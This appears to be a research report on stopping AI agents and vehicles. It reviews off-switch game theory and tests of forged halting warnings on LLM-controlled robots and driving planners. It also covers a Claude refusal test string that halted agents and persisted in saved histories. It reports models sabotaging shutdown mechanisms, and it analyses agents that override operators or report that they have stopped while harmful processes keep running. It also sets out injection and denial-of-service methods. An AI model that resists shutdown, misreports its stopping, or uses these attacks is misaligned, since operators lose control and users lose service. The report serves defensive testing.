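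Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't ensure that an agent will defer. One reason is that the agent may not expect to learn what people really want. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants.

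Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Forged halts are the special case in which every misleading answer is a no.

The threshold is low because Rob starts 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. For the 60/40 plan, deferring would remain the best choice until 40% of answers were misleading. Neth's objection is therefore strongest against confident agents, which an operator would also most need to make doubtful.

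Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but deferring means Rob can't ignore it. If 2% of answers are misleading, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding alone is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel even after a no. An agent like this could ask every time and still override its operator, so a test of the brake has to include refusals of plans that the agent was confident about.

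Overriding Alice can be reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But part of the off-switch game's appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, because the robot would defer while it learned them. Neth points out that once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to specify as the preferences.

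Neth's other reason is that an agent may not value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers may prefer agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents can do better by their own standards if they avoid evidence that might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real agents must approximate it. Neth argues that an agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations.

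Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating still works much better than ignoring uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that roughly approximated their uncertainty did defer, and their decisions were similar to those of a robot that used a more exact method. This is good evidence that approximation doesn't ruin deference in ordinary cases, though it can't rule out the exceptions that Neth describes.

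### When free evidence paralyses

The agents most relevant to a doubt-based brake hold several models without settling on one probability for each event. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele asked in 2016 whether free evidence can be bad for agents with such imprecise beliefs and concluded that Good's result does not extend to them.

An invented example shows how this could happen under the unanimity rule. An agent has a plan that all its models rate as 60% likely to be worth +10 and 40% likely to be worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2 under every model, so the agent acts. Suppose an unread message will label the plan either safe or dangerous, and the models disagree about how often the sender tells the truth, with estimates ranging from 10% to 90%.

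A "dangerous" message lowers the probability that the plan is good to 14% under the model in which the sender is truthful, and a "safe" message lowers it to 14% under the model in which the sender lies. Either way, acting is now worth about −7 under one model, so the agent halts. Before opening the message, the agent can work out that reading it will lead to a halt, worth 0, while acting without reading it is worth 2 under every model. The agent therefore does better by leaving the message unread.

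A program that has to process all its input can't avoid a message this way, but an agent that chooses which files to open or how often to check its inbox could. The agent would also have to foresee its own paralysis, and a simple agent might not.

Knowing more about the sender solves the problem. If the sender tells the truth at least 70% of the time under every model, the agent acts when the message is "safe" and halts when it is "dangerous". Reading the message is then worth at least 3 under every model, so the agent chooses to read it. This is one argument for an authenticated stop, whose sender the agent's system can verify.

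### When the agent knows something the operator doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a robot may then bypass a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same outcome.

In the main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

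| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is new-version.

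Giving the person more information, an obvious remedy, can make the assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant in which the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. In the best arrangement, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking if the person can see the whole version number. The extra information helps the pair only by letting them avoid the worst outcome, a crash with a payoff of −5, and they can avoid it only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

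Letting the assistant send a short message can also reduce deference. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, always asking is among the best policies. In the file example, the person would then approve exactly when the code matched the computer, which gives an average of 2. An agent that halts should therefore send its evidence with its question. If it asks only "Shall I continue?", the operator has less information to decide with, and the agent has more reason not to ask next time.

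These results assume that two parties with the same goal cooperate as well as possible. A real assistant may not find the best way to cooperate, and the payoffs may leave out things the person cares about, which is one reason Garber and colleagues think avoiding shutdown can be worrying even when it maximises the payoff.

### When several agents share an operator

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer alone still defer as a group. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget and earns 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes chooses badly.

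If the other campaign is off, each agent slightly prefers waiting for the manager (worth 0.49) to launching (worth 0.48). Once both agents can launch, the only stable outcome in which neither chooses at random is that both launch without asking. If the second agent launches and the first waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent can prevent this by launching too, which it values at −0.10, compared with −0.18 for waiting. The same reasoning applies to the second agent.

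The problem disappears if the values of the two actions add up, because neither agent's choice then affects what the other's action is worth. Agents that defer alone then also defer together, however many there are. Even a small interaction between the values can change this. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would defer alone, since the limit from the earlier formula is 0.5. But if the other agent launches, the first agent's launch is worth 0.55, so it stops deferring.

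Agrawal and colleagues report the failure across many ways of combining two actions, and consider it typical when the actions' joint value isn't the sum of their separate values. Their model leaves out communication between the agents, which could help or hurt. Designers of a fleet or team of agents therefore can't rely on testing one agent at a time.

### The case for incomplete preferences and a strict priority for stopping

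Benavoli and colleagues give the strongest reply to these objections, arguing that safe agents need both uncertainty and a way to represent incomplete preferences. They set out the following conditions for deferring to a person when asking has no drawback.

| | Robot is certain what the person wants | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
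| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the person's knowledge is worth more than their errors cost |

Real operators belong in the bottom row, where uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. As Benavoli and colleagues point out in reply to Neth, their model includes human error from the start, but their result for that case agrees with Neth's conclusion that a robot may have good reason not to defer.

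Benavoli and colleagues start their argument for incomplete preferences with how developers ask people what they want. Someone choosing a flight may care about both price and journey time, and may be unable to rank a cheap, slow flight against an expensive, fast one. If a questionnaire forces a choice, the person may pick one flight today and the other tomorrow. The robot treats this inconsistency as error and can then conclude that it shouldn't defer to the person, even though the person made no mistake. The researchers prove that letting people say they can't compare two options removes this problem. They add that developers usually train language models on the same kind of forced choices.

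A robot that accepts such answers prefers one action to another only if it is better on every measure. Otherwise it stays undecided and does nothing, much like an agent under the unanimity rule. Benavoli and colleagues also say that a robot can use ordinary, precise probabilities to learn about a person whose preferences are incomplete. This offers a way to prevent evidence avoidance, because a robot with a single probability that a sender is honest would not face the paralysing message described above. An agent that keeps several models and gives each a veto lacks this protection.

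For shutdown commands, they propose something stronger than doubt. The robot ranks its options first by whether they comply with the command and uses the value of its tasks only to break ties, just as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. A finite bonus for obeying fails once there are enough tasks. If the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the robot obeys with three tasks left, worth 90, but not with four, worth 120. An infinite bonus fails too, because every obedient option is then infinitely good and the robot can't choose between them.

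Benavoli and colleagues think strict priority works for shutdown because "shut down when told" is a fairly clear instruction. They warn that giving a vaguer rule the same priority could paralyse a robot. For example, a robot that put "do not kill" before everything else might never drive, since every journey carries some risk. A warning about an overheating motor is closer to the vague rule, because the agent has to judge whether the warning is true and which actions it rules out. Their proof supports giving operators an explicit stop command, but doesn't show that doubt alone would be enough. They also leave open how to build the strict priority into a working system.

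In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should outrank the user's messages. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent gives an instruction priority just because its developer intended it to.

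### Four failures to test for

A designer can't determine by calculation alone whether a particular agent will stop, because deployed agents don't compute the values in these games. Operators need to induce doubt in a realistic copy of the system and record what happens. They should check the state of the world, since an agent can report that it has stopped while something it started is still running. A few successes are weak evidence, but if the agent halts in all of 300 independent trials, operators can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions.

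**The agent resolves the doubt.** An agent told that a motor may be overheating might read a thermometer, find the motor cool and go back to work. That is good behaviour if the warning was false, but it defeats the brake if the operator had another reason to stop the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a more serious version of this problem. The person is the only source of information in their game, but they recognise that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

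Forged halts make this more tempting. Suppose the robot can run a check that correctly identifies good and bad plans 90% of the time. For the 60/40 plan, relying on the check is worth 5, a little less than the 6 from deferring to a reliable person. If an attacker blocks more than one in six good plans, the robot does better by relying on the check than by deferring. Without the check, the attacker would have to block more than two in three before the robot did better by acting on its own.

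To test for this, operators can leave reassuring evidence where the agent will find it, some of it accurate and some out of date. They measure how long the agent stays halted and whether it waits for a reply before resuming. If operators need ten minutes to respond and the agent resolves its doubts in two, the halt is too short to be a useful brake, however carefully the agent investigated. A minimum halt time that the agent can't shorten would help.

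**The doubt concerns the wrong action.** An operator who wants to stop an agent from sending confidential files might warn it that the email server is insecure. The agent then uploads the files to a shared folder instead. This is a sensible response to the warning, which gave no reason to doubt the folder, but it doesn't stop the transfer.

Before the test, someone other than the person who wrote the warning should list every way the agent could cause the same harm. The operators should then induce the doubt while leaving all of these options open, and count the halt as a success only if the agent uses none of them. They should repeat the test with other agents running, since one agent may hand the job to another, or act because it expects another to act.

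**The harmful process is already running.** Suppose an agent has started a pump that is flooding a basement. Doubt returns the agent to its default, which is to take no new action, so the pump keeps running. Doubt can also stop the agent from turning the pump off. Under the unanimity rule, the agent leaves it on if it might be cooling a machine that would otherwise catch fire. The same can happen with a scheduled payment or a program that is deleting old records.

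A tester induces the doubt while a process is under way, waits for a fixed time and measures the water level, the money sent or the number of records deleted. If the harm continues, more doubt won't help, so the designer has to make stopping the process part of the agent's default or give operators a separate way to stop it.

**Operators lose credibility by feigning doubt.** An operator may be tempted to falsely report an overheating motor because the agent responds to such warnings. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their game a person gains nothing by misleading the robot, since it is already trying to do what the person wants and a plain request would work just as well. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that would ignore a plain request, and that is the case where an operator would be most tempted to bluff. It also covers only a single exchange. An earlier paper, *The AI off-switch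 problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), lists repeated exchanges as a question for future work.

Repeated bluffing is likely to make an agent ignore true warnings. Suppose an agent estimates the share of warnings that are true by adding one to the number of true warnings it has received and dividing by the total number of warnings plus two. After 19 false warnings and no true ones, its estimate is 1/21, just under 5%. If it disregards possibilities below 5%, it will ignore the next warning even if the motor really is on fire. The agent can't tell operators' warnings from attackers', so false warnings from either have the same effect.

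Operators can measure whether false alarms teach the agent to ignore warnings by sending a long series of false warnings, letting the agent discover each time that nothing was wrong, and tracking how often it still halts. The series should end with a true warning backed by evidence. Operators should run the test on a copy of the agent, erase the copy's memory afterwards, and keep the records out of later training. Otherwise the deployed agent will learn from the test to ignore warnings.

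## Testing whether outsiders can halt robots and vehicles

An outsider with no authority over an agent can halt it by putting a believable warning or obstacle in front of it. Researchers have measured how often this works on robots controlled by language models and on driverless-car software.

### A test on household robots

In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal ran the experiment closest to the warehouse example, using simulated household robots controlled by a language model. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the robot had supposedly heard. It then chose one of about 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person.

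The attacker could add short phrases to the transcript but couldn't change the pictures, the task or the developer's instructions. Eight of the fifteen phrases told or begged the robot to stop (three in Chinese), and the other seven described a hazard, such as smoke near a battery. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Each worked under seven sets of instructions, one that treated speech as trustworthy and six that asked the model to be careful about it in some way.

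Steinberg and Gal also varied how speech reached the model. In one setup, the operator's words and everyone else's arrived in the same transcript. In another, a label marked each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator typed instructions, and the transcript contained only the surrounding speech.

The researchers counted hard stops, in which the robot chose to stop, and disruptions, a wider category that also includes alerting a person or merely acknowledging the warning instead of taking the next step of the task.

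### Fewer hard stops, but still little work

The table shows the results for the five phrases that caused the most hard stops, averaged over the four models. Steinberg and Gal report the hard-stop averages, and the disruption averages are calculated from their figures for each model.

| Instruction about speech | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
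| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and ask the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all warnings and commands in speech | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The instruction about registered voices did little to reduce hard stops, probably because a model that reads a transcript can't check the speaker's voice. Waiting for three warnings reduced them the most, but an attacker with a speaker can easily play a warning three times.

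Telling the models to ignore speech cut hard stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but with Qwen it mostly replaced them with another kind of disruption. Qwen made a hard stop in only 10% of trials but failed to continue its task in 98%. In 88%, it replied that it had noted the warning and would carry on, instead of taking its next action.

The warnings caused substantial disruption, but much less than 98%, because Qwen often stalled under the same instruction even when nobody had given a warning. After subtracting those cases, Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of the 98% to the attack. Elsewhere they say that Qwen's disruption without an attack never exceeded 59.8%, which would leave at least 38 points.

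The wider measure also counts some sensible behaviour as failure. When the robot is instructed to slow down and ask, it is meant to alert the operator, yet every alert counts as disruption. The same problem affects the results for individual phrases, which pool all seven sets of instructions and come from the arrangement with a single transcript. A report of a gas leak caused a hard stop in 5.0% of trials on average but disruption in 59.0%, slightly more than any command to stop did. Many people would want a household robot to tell someone about a possible gas leak. But an attacker who can trigger these alerts every few minutes still keeps the robot from its chores, and the people it alerts may learn to ignore it.

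### Why the robots also missed real hazards

Instructions that protect a robot from false warnings can make it ignore true ones. When Steinberg and Gal told the models to ignore speech, all four responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. Under that instruction, attackers also had the least success stopping GPT-5 Nano, causing hard stops in 1.7% of trials.

The 7% figure alone doesn't show how much the instruction weakened the models' response to hazards. Across all seven sets of instructions combined, descriptions of hazards rarely caused hard stops, with rates from 1.7% for a cracked beam to 10.9% for an overheating motor. The models may have responded poorly to spoken hazards even without the instruction, which may then have weakened their response further.

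The conflict doesn't depend on the exact figure. As in the warehouse, a true warning about a hot motor and a forged one can look identical to the model. When they do, new instructions that make it ignore 90% of the forged warnings will also make it ignore 90% of the true ones, however the instructions are worded. To tell the warnings apart, the model needs more information, such as the motor's temperature or proof of who is speaking.

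The results for single phrases fit this account. The models seldom stopped for hazards that a camera could have shown, such as a spill on the floor (2.4%) or a child approaching (2.0%). They stopped more often for the overheating motor, which a camera could not rule out.

The rate of hard stops also depended on how speech reached the model. Across all fifteen phrases and seven sets of instructions, it ranged from 4.9% to 14.0% in the two arrangements where the operator spoke, and from 2.2% to 3.9% where the operator typed. These rates are far below those in the table because they include the weak phrases. Labelling speakers as verified or unknown clearly helped only InternVL, whose rate fell from 11.8% to 4.9%. The lower rates with typing are one reason to carry operators' commands separately, but the cause of the drop is unclear because Steinberg and Gal describe the typed arrangement inconsistently.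 They place the attacker's phrase in the transcript in one passage and in the operator's text message in another.

### When two warnings seem independent

Two different warnings halted the robots more often than the same warning given twice. The next table shows hard stops for the six most effective phrases.

| Warnings given | Gemini | InternVL | Qwen | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
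| The same one twice | 75.0% | 35.8% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Two different ones | 77.5% | 65.8% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

On Qwen, two different warnings caused hard stops in 90.0% of trials, compared with 45.8% when the same warning was repeated. The gap was almost as large in relative terms on InternVL, but on Gemini it was only 2.5 points until a third warning was added. Steinberg and Gal report a two- to eightfold effect in their summary, which is more than these figures support.

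They attribute this to the models treating different warnings as independent evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows why that would matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of danger, and a warning is ten times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. One warning raises the chance of danger to about 9%, and a second, independent warning raises it to about 50%. But if one hidden speaker plays both, the second warning would have followed the first whether or not there was danger, so it adds no evidence and the chance should stay at about 9%.

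An agent that counts one source several times gives the attacker far more influence than one source deserves. If the agent follows the unanimity rule, this could also add a far-fetched model to its plausible set and so halt it. Repeating the same words helps the attacker less, because the repeated messages look like they come from one source.

Steinberg and Gal present the idea of independent witnesses as a hypothesis, and the models' written reasoning offers some support for it. When the models stopped after two different warnings, 63.0% of their explanations mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning. Other results count against a simpler explanation the researchers considered, that two phrases just give the attacker two chances of hitting on an effective one. If so, two commands to stop should work better than a command and a hazard, since hazards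 are much weaker on their own. Instead, the mixed pair did slightly better, with 31.3% against 28.0%, and three mixed warnings did better still, with 45.3% against 37.6%. These differences are modest, though, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

### Repeated warnings and safety training

False warnings were more effective in longer conversations. Steinberg and Gal ran four-turn conversations in which each model could see its earlier replies. When speech was trusted, Qwen made a hard stop in 87.0% of the turns that contained a warning, compared with 28.2% for isolated decisions. InternVL's rate rose from 17.6% to 78.2%. The models showed no sign of learning to ignore false warnings, but four turns are too few to show whether they would do so after a week of them.

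At least in Qwen, the tendency to stop seems to come from following instructions in general rather than from safety training, so a developer probably couldn't prevent the halts by weakening that training. Steinberg and Gal compared Qwen with a version that had much of the effect of its safety training removed. The altered version made hard stops in 14.5% of trials and the original in 13.8%. The altered version was also no more useful, since it failed to get on with its task in 65% to 95% of trials when there was no attack.

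### How far the results reach

Steinberg and Gal tested only the model's decisions. They wrote the phrases straight into the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot would pick them up over kitchen noise or recognise the words correctly. A real robot would also have motors, sensors and perhaps a separate safety controller, none of which were tested. The only defences they tried were instructions to the model, so it is unclear how well a voice check, a heat sensor or another safeguard outside the model would work.

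The choice of models is another limitation. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano were cheaper, faster versions of their makers' models, and all four models are well behind the strongest of 2026. A stronger model might better assess whether a warning fits the scene, but it couldn't distinguish a true warning from a forged one if its inputs were the same.

Attackers can also use false sensor data instead of speech. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) fed false distance readings to a simulated wheeled robot run by the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The readings showed a clear path ahead, but the robot stopped in all 30 runs because they also showed obstacles on every other side. The attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages and could have used it to control the motors directly, whereas someone with a loudspeaker needs no such access.

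### Cars that stop for objects beside the road

Driverless cars had a similar weakness before language models began to control robots. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied planners, the parts of driving software that decide whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. The planners they tested were conventional programs with written rules. The attacker could only add ordinary things to the scene, such as a cardboard box beside the road, a parked bicycle or another car driving normally.

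These flaws don't crash the software or make the car hit anything, so testers have to define when stopping is wrong. Wan and colleagues wrote rules based on driving norms. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane. Their tool, PlanFuzz, places objects that satisfy such a rule and checks whether the planner stops anyway. If the planner doesn't stop, PlanFuzz uses calculations in the planner's code to measure how close it came to stopping, for example by comparing the gap the planner calculated with the width of the car. It then adjusts the objects and tries again.

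PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and in Autoware, another open-source system. It took an average of 46 seconds per flaw. A general-purpose testing tool, which lacked the driving rules and the measure of closeness, found none of the nine in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws could make a car stop permanently. One could keep the car from changing lanes, so that it might never reach its destination, and one made it brake hard.

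The best-known flaw came from the 1.2-metre buffer that Autoware kept from every object. In a lane 3.5 metres wide with a box just outside each edge, the two buffers left only 1.1 metres for the car. A typical test car is 2.11 metres wide, including its mirrors, so the planner treated the lane as blocked, even though the lane was empty and a car in the middle would have passed each box with about 70 centimetres to spare.

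Apollo's buffer was 0.4 metres, which leaves 2.7 metres of the same lane, enough for the car. But some city lanes are only 2.7 metres wide, so the buffers leave 1.9 metres and Apollo stops too. Widening a buffer, like adding plausible models under the unanimity rule, can rule out paths but never allow new ones.

In a simulator, the car running Autoware stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues then marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park and placed a box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car while Autoware processed the sensor data, and the software returned a decision to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore also occurs with real sensor data, though no real car stopped by itself.

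Another flaw involved junctions where every driver has a stop sign and whoever arrives first goes first. Apollo kept a list of the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived before it, and waited for them to leave. The list included bicycles up to five metres from the centre of a lane, even some parked off the road. These never left, so the car waited forever. Apollo had time limits to end such waits, but the researchers found an arrangement of bicycles that defeated them. A designer who relies on a timer to end a halt should therefore test the timer as well.

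Wan and colleagues think only one of the nine flaws is a programming mistake. The other eight come from deliberately cautious settings, which are harder to change because a smaller buffer may allow the collisions it is meant to prevent. The researchers suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows down. If the buffer fell to 0.5 metres at walking pace, for example, the car would have 2.5 metres of the 3.5-metre lane and could slowly pass the boxes instead of stopping.

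Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, pointed out in a UC Irvine statement (2022) that a car can't distinguish objects left by accident from objects placed to stop it. This matters less for the car's planner than for a robot that hears a warning, because the car can safely drive past a box outside its lane whatever the reason it is there.

### What later tests found

The flaws in Apollo 5.0 remained in version 6.0. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (January 2026) tested version 7.0 in 20,635 simulated drives with one other vehicle on the road. They found 520 failures, which they traced to 15 causes. In at least 156 of the failures, the car stood still when it should have moved. They didn't place objects beside the road, so their results don't show whether the flaws that PlanFuzz found are still there.

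One of the new faults could leave a car permanently stuck at a stop sign. Apollo makes a car halt at the sign by placing a virtual wall across the road, which the code that handles stop signs later removes. If the car had to plan a new route just after its front crossed the line, Apollo switched to its ordinary lane-following code, which can't remove the wall. Kim and colleagues patched this fault and three others, and saw no side effects.

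They also found that the same planner that could stop permanently on an open road sometimes failed to stop when it should have. In 54 cases the car was still moving when it should have completed an emergency stop, and in 103 it failed to pull over as ordered.

Tests of newer versions of Autoware gave similarly mixed results. In a real-world experiment in *Autoware.Flex* (2024), a car on a road with one lane in each direction stopped in front of a traffic cone and stayed there until a person told it to go round. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported simulated tests of Autoware.Universe, the latest version. The software overreacted in 81% of cases where another car cut in, and it sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault the developers fixed after the researchers reported it.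 It also hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed the road away from a crossing. Those cases were deliberately hard, but they show that a system can be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another, so how often it stops overall does not by itself determine how safe it is.

### Traffic cones and robotaxis

None of these tests covered the private software of commercial robotaxis, but protesters in San Francisco soon showed that ordinary objects could halt those vehicles too. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video explaining how to disable an empty Waymo or Cruise robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group called its campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it for a state regulator's decision on letting the companies expand, Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*.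 Cruise said the protest had little impact on its fleet.

KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report from August 2023, describes two people running up to a car and putting a cone on its bonnet. The car's side lights began flashing orange, and it stopped moving. According to the report, the group had done this dozens of times over a few months, and a car would stay put until somebody removed the cone. Neither Waymo nor Cruise explained to NPR why a cone stopped their cars. Ziwen Wan, the lead researcher on PlanFuzz, told NPR that developers make self-driving software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. But Wan had studied only open-source systems, so this is an informed guess about the two companies' cars.

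A car has no reason to stop for a box outside its lane, but it may well have one when protesters put a cone on its bonnet, since the cone could block a sensor or fall into the road. Recovery was the greater problem, because a remote worker can tell a car that its path is clear but can't lift a cone, so each halt lasted until a person reached the car. During Waymo's power-cut stall in 2025, by contrast, most cars eventually drove on by themselves.

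People can still stop robotaxis with traffic cones. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has been blocking Waymo cars with his own car, placing cones around them and throwing eggs at them. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it found no damage, although it was still collecting evidence. Stopping a car without damaging it can therefore be hard to punish, even if it takes the car out of service.

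Waymo's cars don't stop for every cone, however. In May 2026, a Waymo car on Highway 101 drove through the cones of a real construction zone and then sped up, according to a passenger's account in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

### What a tester should measure

Testers need trials for both false halts and missed halts, along with ordinary runs for comparison. If they count only false halts, an agent can do well by ignoring everything. PlanFuzz has this weakness if used alone, since a planner that never stopped would pass all its checks. Counting only missed halts would instead favor an agent that never moves.

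| Trial | What the agent should do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| No warning and no danger | Keep working | Stops and delays that happen anyway |
| Forged warning and no danger | Keep working, perhaps after a quick check | Hard stops, false alerts and time lost |
| True warning of a danger the sensors can detect | Stop, or do whatever else is safe | Share of warnings heeded, and how quickly |
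| True warning of a danger the sensors can't detect | The same | The same, for comparison with forged warnings about that danger |

The test in the last row is the hardest to pass and the easiest to leave out. A robot may do well on spills and approaching children because it can see them, but be unable to tell a true report of an overheating motor from a false one. If it stops for 80% of the true reports and 80% of the forged ones, it isn't distinguishing between them.

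The choice of warnings can change the result as much as the choice of agent. In Steinberg and Gal's experiment, the most effective phrase caused about 20 times as many hard stops as the least effective one. The two models from Chinese developers responded most strongly to commands in Chinese, and the two from American developers to commands in English. A tester who tries one English sentence on each robot could therefore rank the robots wrongly. The test set should include several languages and several different warnings from the same source, since a robot that keeps going after one warning may stop after two.

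Tests of vehicles can use harmless objects near the road in place of forged warnings, and obstacles that block the road in place of true ones. A tester can move a box outwards from the middle of the lane in small steps and record where the car no longer treats it as an obstacle. The car is open to attack if it still stops when the box is well outside the lane, and dangerous if it drives on when the box is in its path. Testers should also record how the halt ends, because a car that can drive on by itself loses less time than one that needs someone to come and restart it.

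Delays should be measured separately from hard stops, because a robot can lose much of its working time without ever stopping. Suppose a robot makes a decision every five seconds, and a speaker plays a warning before every second decision. If the robot acknowledges 88% of the warnings, as Qwen did when told to ignore speech, and each acknowledgement replaces a useful action, it loses 44% of its useful actions. A ten-minute job then takes about 18 minutes. A car that gives up a lane change also keeps moving, so counting stops would miss the failure, even though it could keep the car from ever arriving. Comparing how long each job takes with and without warnings would reveal both problems.

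Some delays happen before the agent chooses an action. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks that make a model do far more computation than usual, sometimes without changing its answer. A monitor that checks only whether answers are right can miss such an attack. Gu and colleagues note that the harm depends on how much spare time the system has and what it does when an answer is late. If the fallback is to stop, a late answer halts the machine just as a false warning would. Testers should therefore time decisions on the complete machine, with its real deadlines and fallback.

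## A test string that halted Claude agents

For a time, anyone could use a fixed string of characters to halt some agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, without giving them a reason to doubt. Anthropic had published the string so that developers could test their software, and a Claude session could end if the model read any text containing it. Others used it to keep Claude off a website, to stop an unwelcome agent on Wikipedia and to protect malware from analysis.

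### How one line of text ended a session

Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check for text that breaks its policies. If a classifier flags a violation while Claude is answering, the answer stops and the developer's software receives a refusal code. Originally, the code came with no explanation, so software that wasn't built to handle it could leave the user with half a sentence. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string so that they could trigger a refusal on purpose. The security researcher Nick Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string gave the same result every time and spared developers from writing a prompt that really broke the rules.

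But the string also worked outside developers' own tests. Claude reads its instructions, the conversation and anything its tools have fetched as one long text, called the context, so when an agent opened a web page, log or file containing the string, the session stopped. In January 2026, a security researcher who posts as morattisec reported that even sending Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what the page was seemed to halt it.

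The halt could also outlast the session. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the software around it saves the conversation and resends it with each new request. Once the saved history contained the string, every new request contained it too. Anthropic warned on its page that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the refused turn.

Suppose an agent runs once an hour, and every sixth run opens a page containing the string. If each run starts with an empty history, the agent loses four of its 24 runs a day. If the runs share a history, the first visit to the page halts that run and every later one, even those that don't open the page. Deleting the string from the page doesn't help, because the shared history still contains a copy.

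### From a spam defence to Wikipedia

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal site, hoping to reduce spam written by language models. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice from the safety filters. Aphyr expected the string to take a few days to work everywhere, because Claude often reads a stored copy of a page. The string stopped Claude for spammers and ordinary readers alike, including people who only wanted a summary of a post.

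In the comments, one reader rightly worried that publicity would lead someone to build a filter, and another correctly predicted that Anthropic would remove the string from its documentation. On 21 January 2026 the developer Peter Steinberger added a filter to Clawdbot, an open-source personal assistant later renamed OpenClaw. The code, which Traces reproduces, replaces the start of the string with harmless words to stop it "poisoning session transcripts". The filter cleaned the message that started each run but not the pages the agent fetched during the run.

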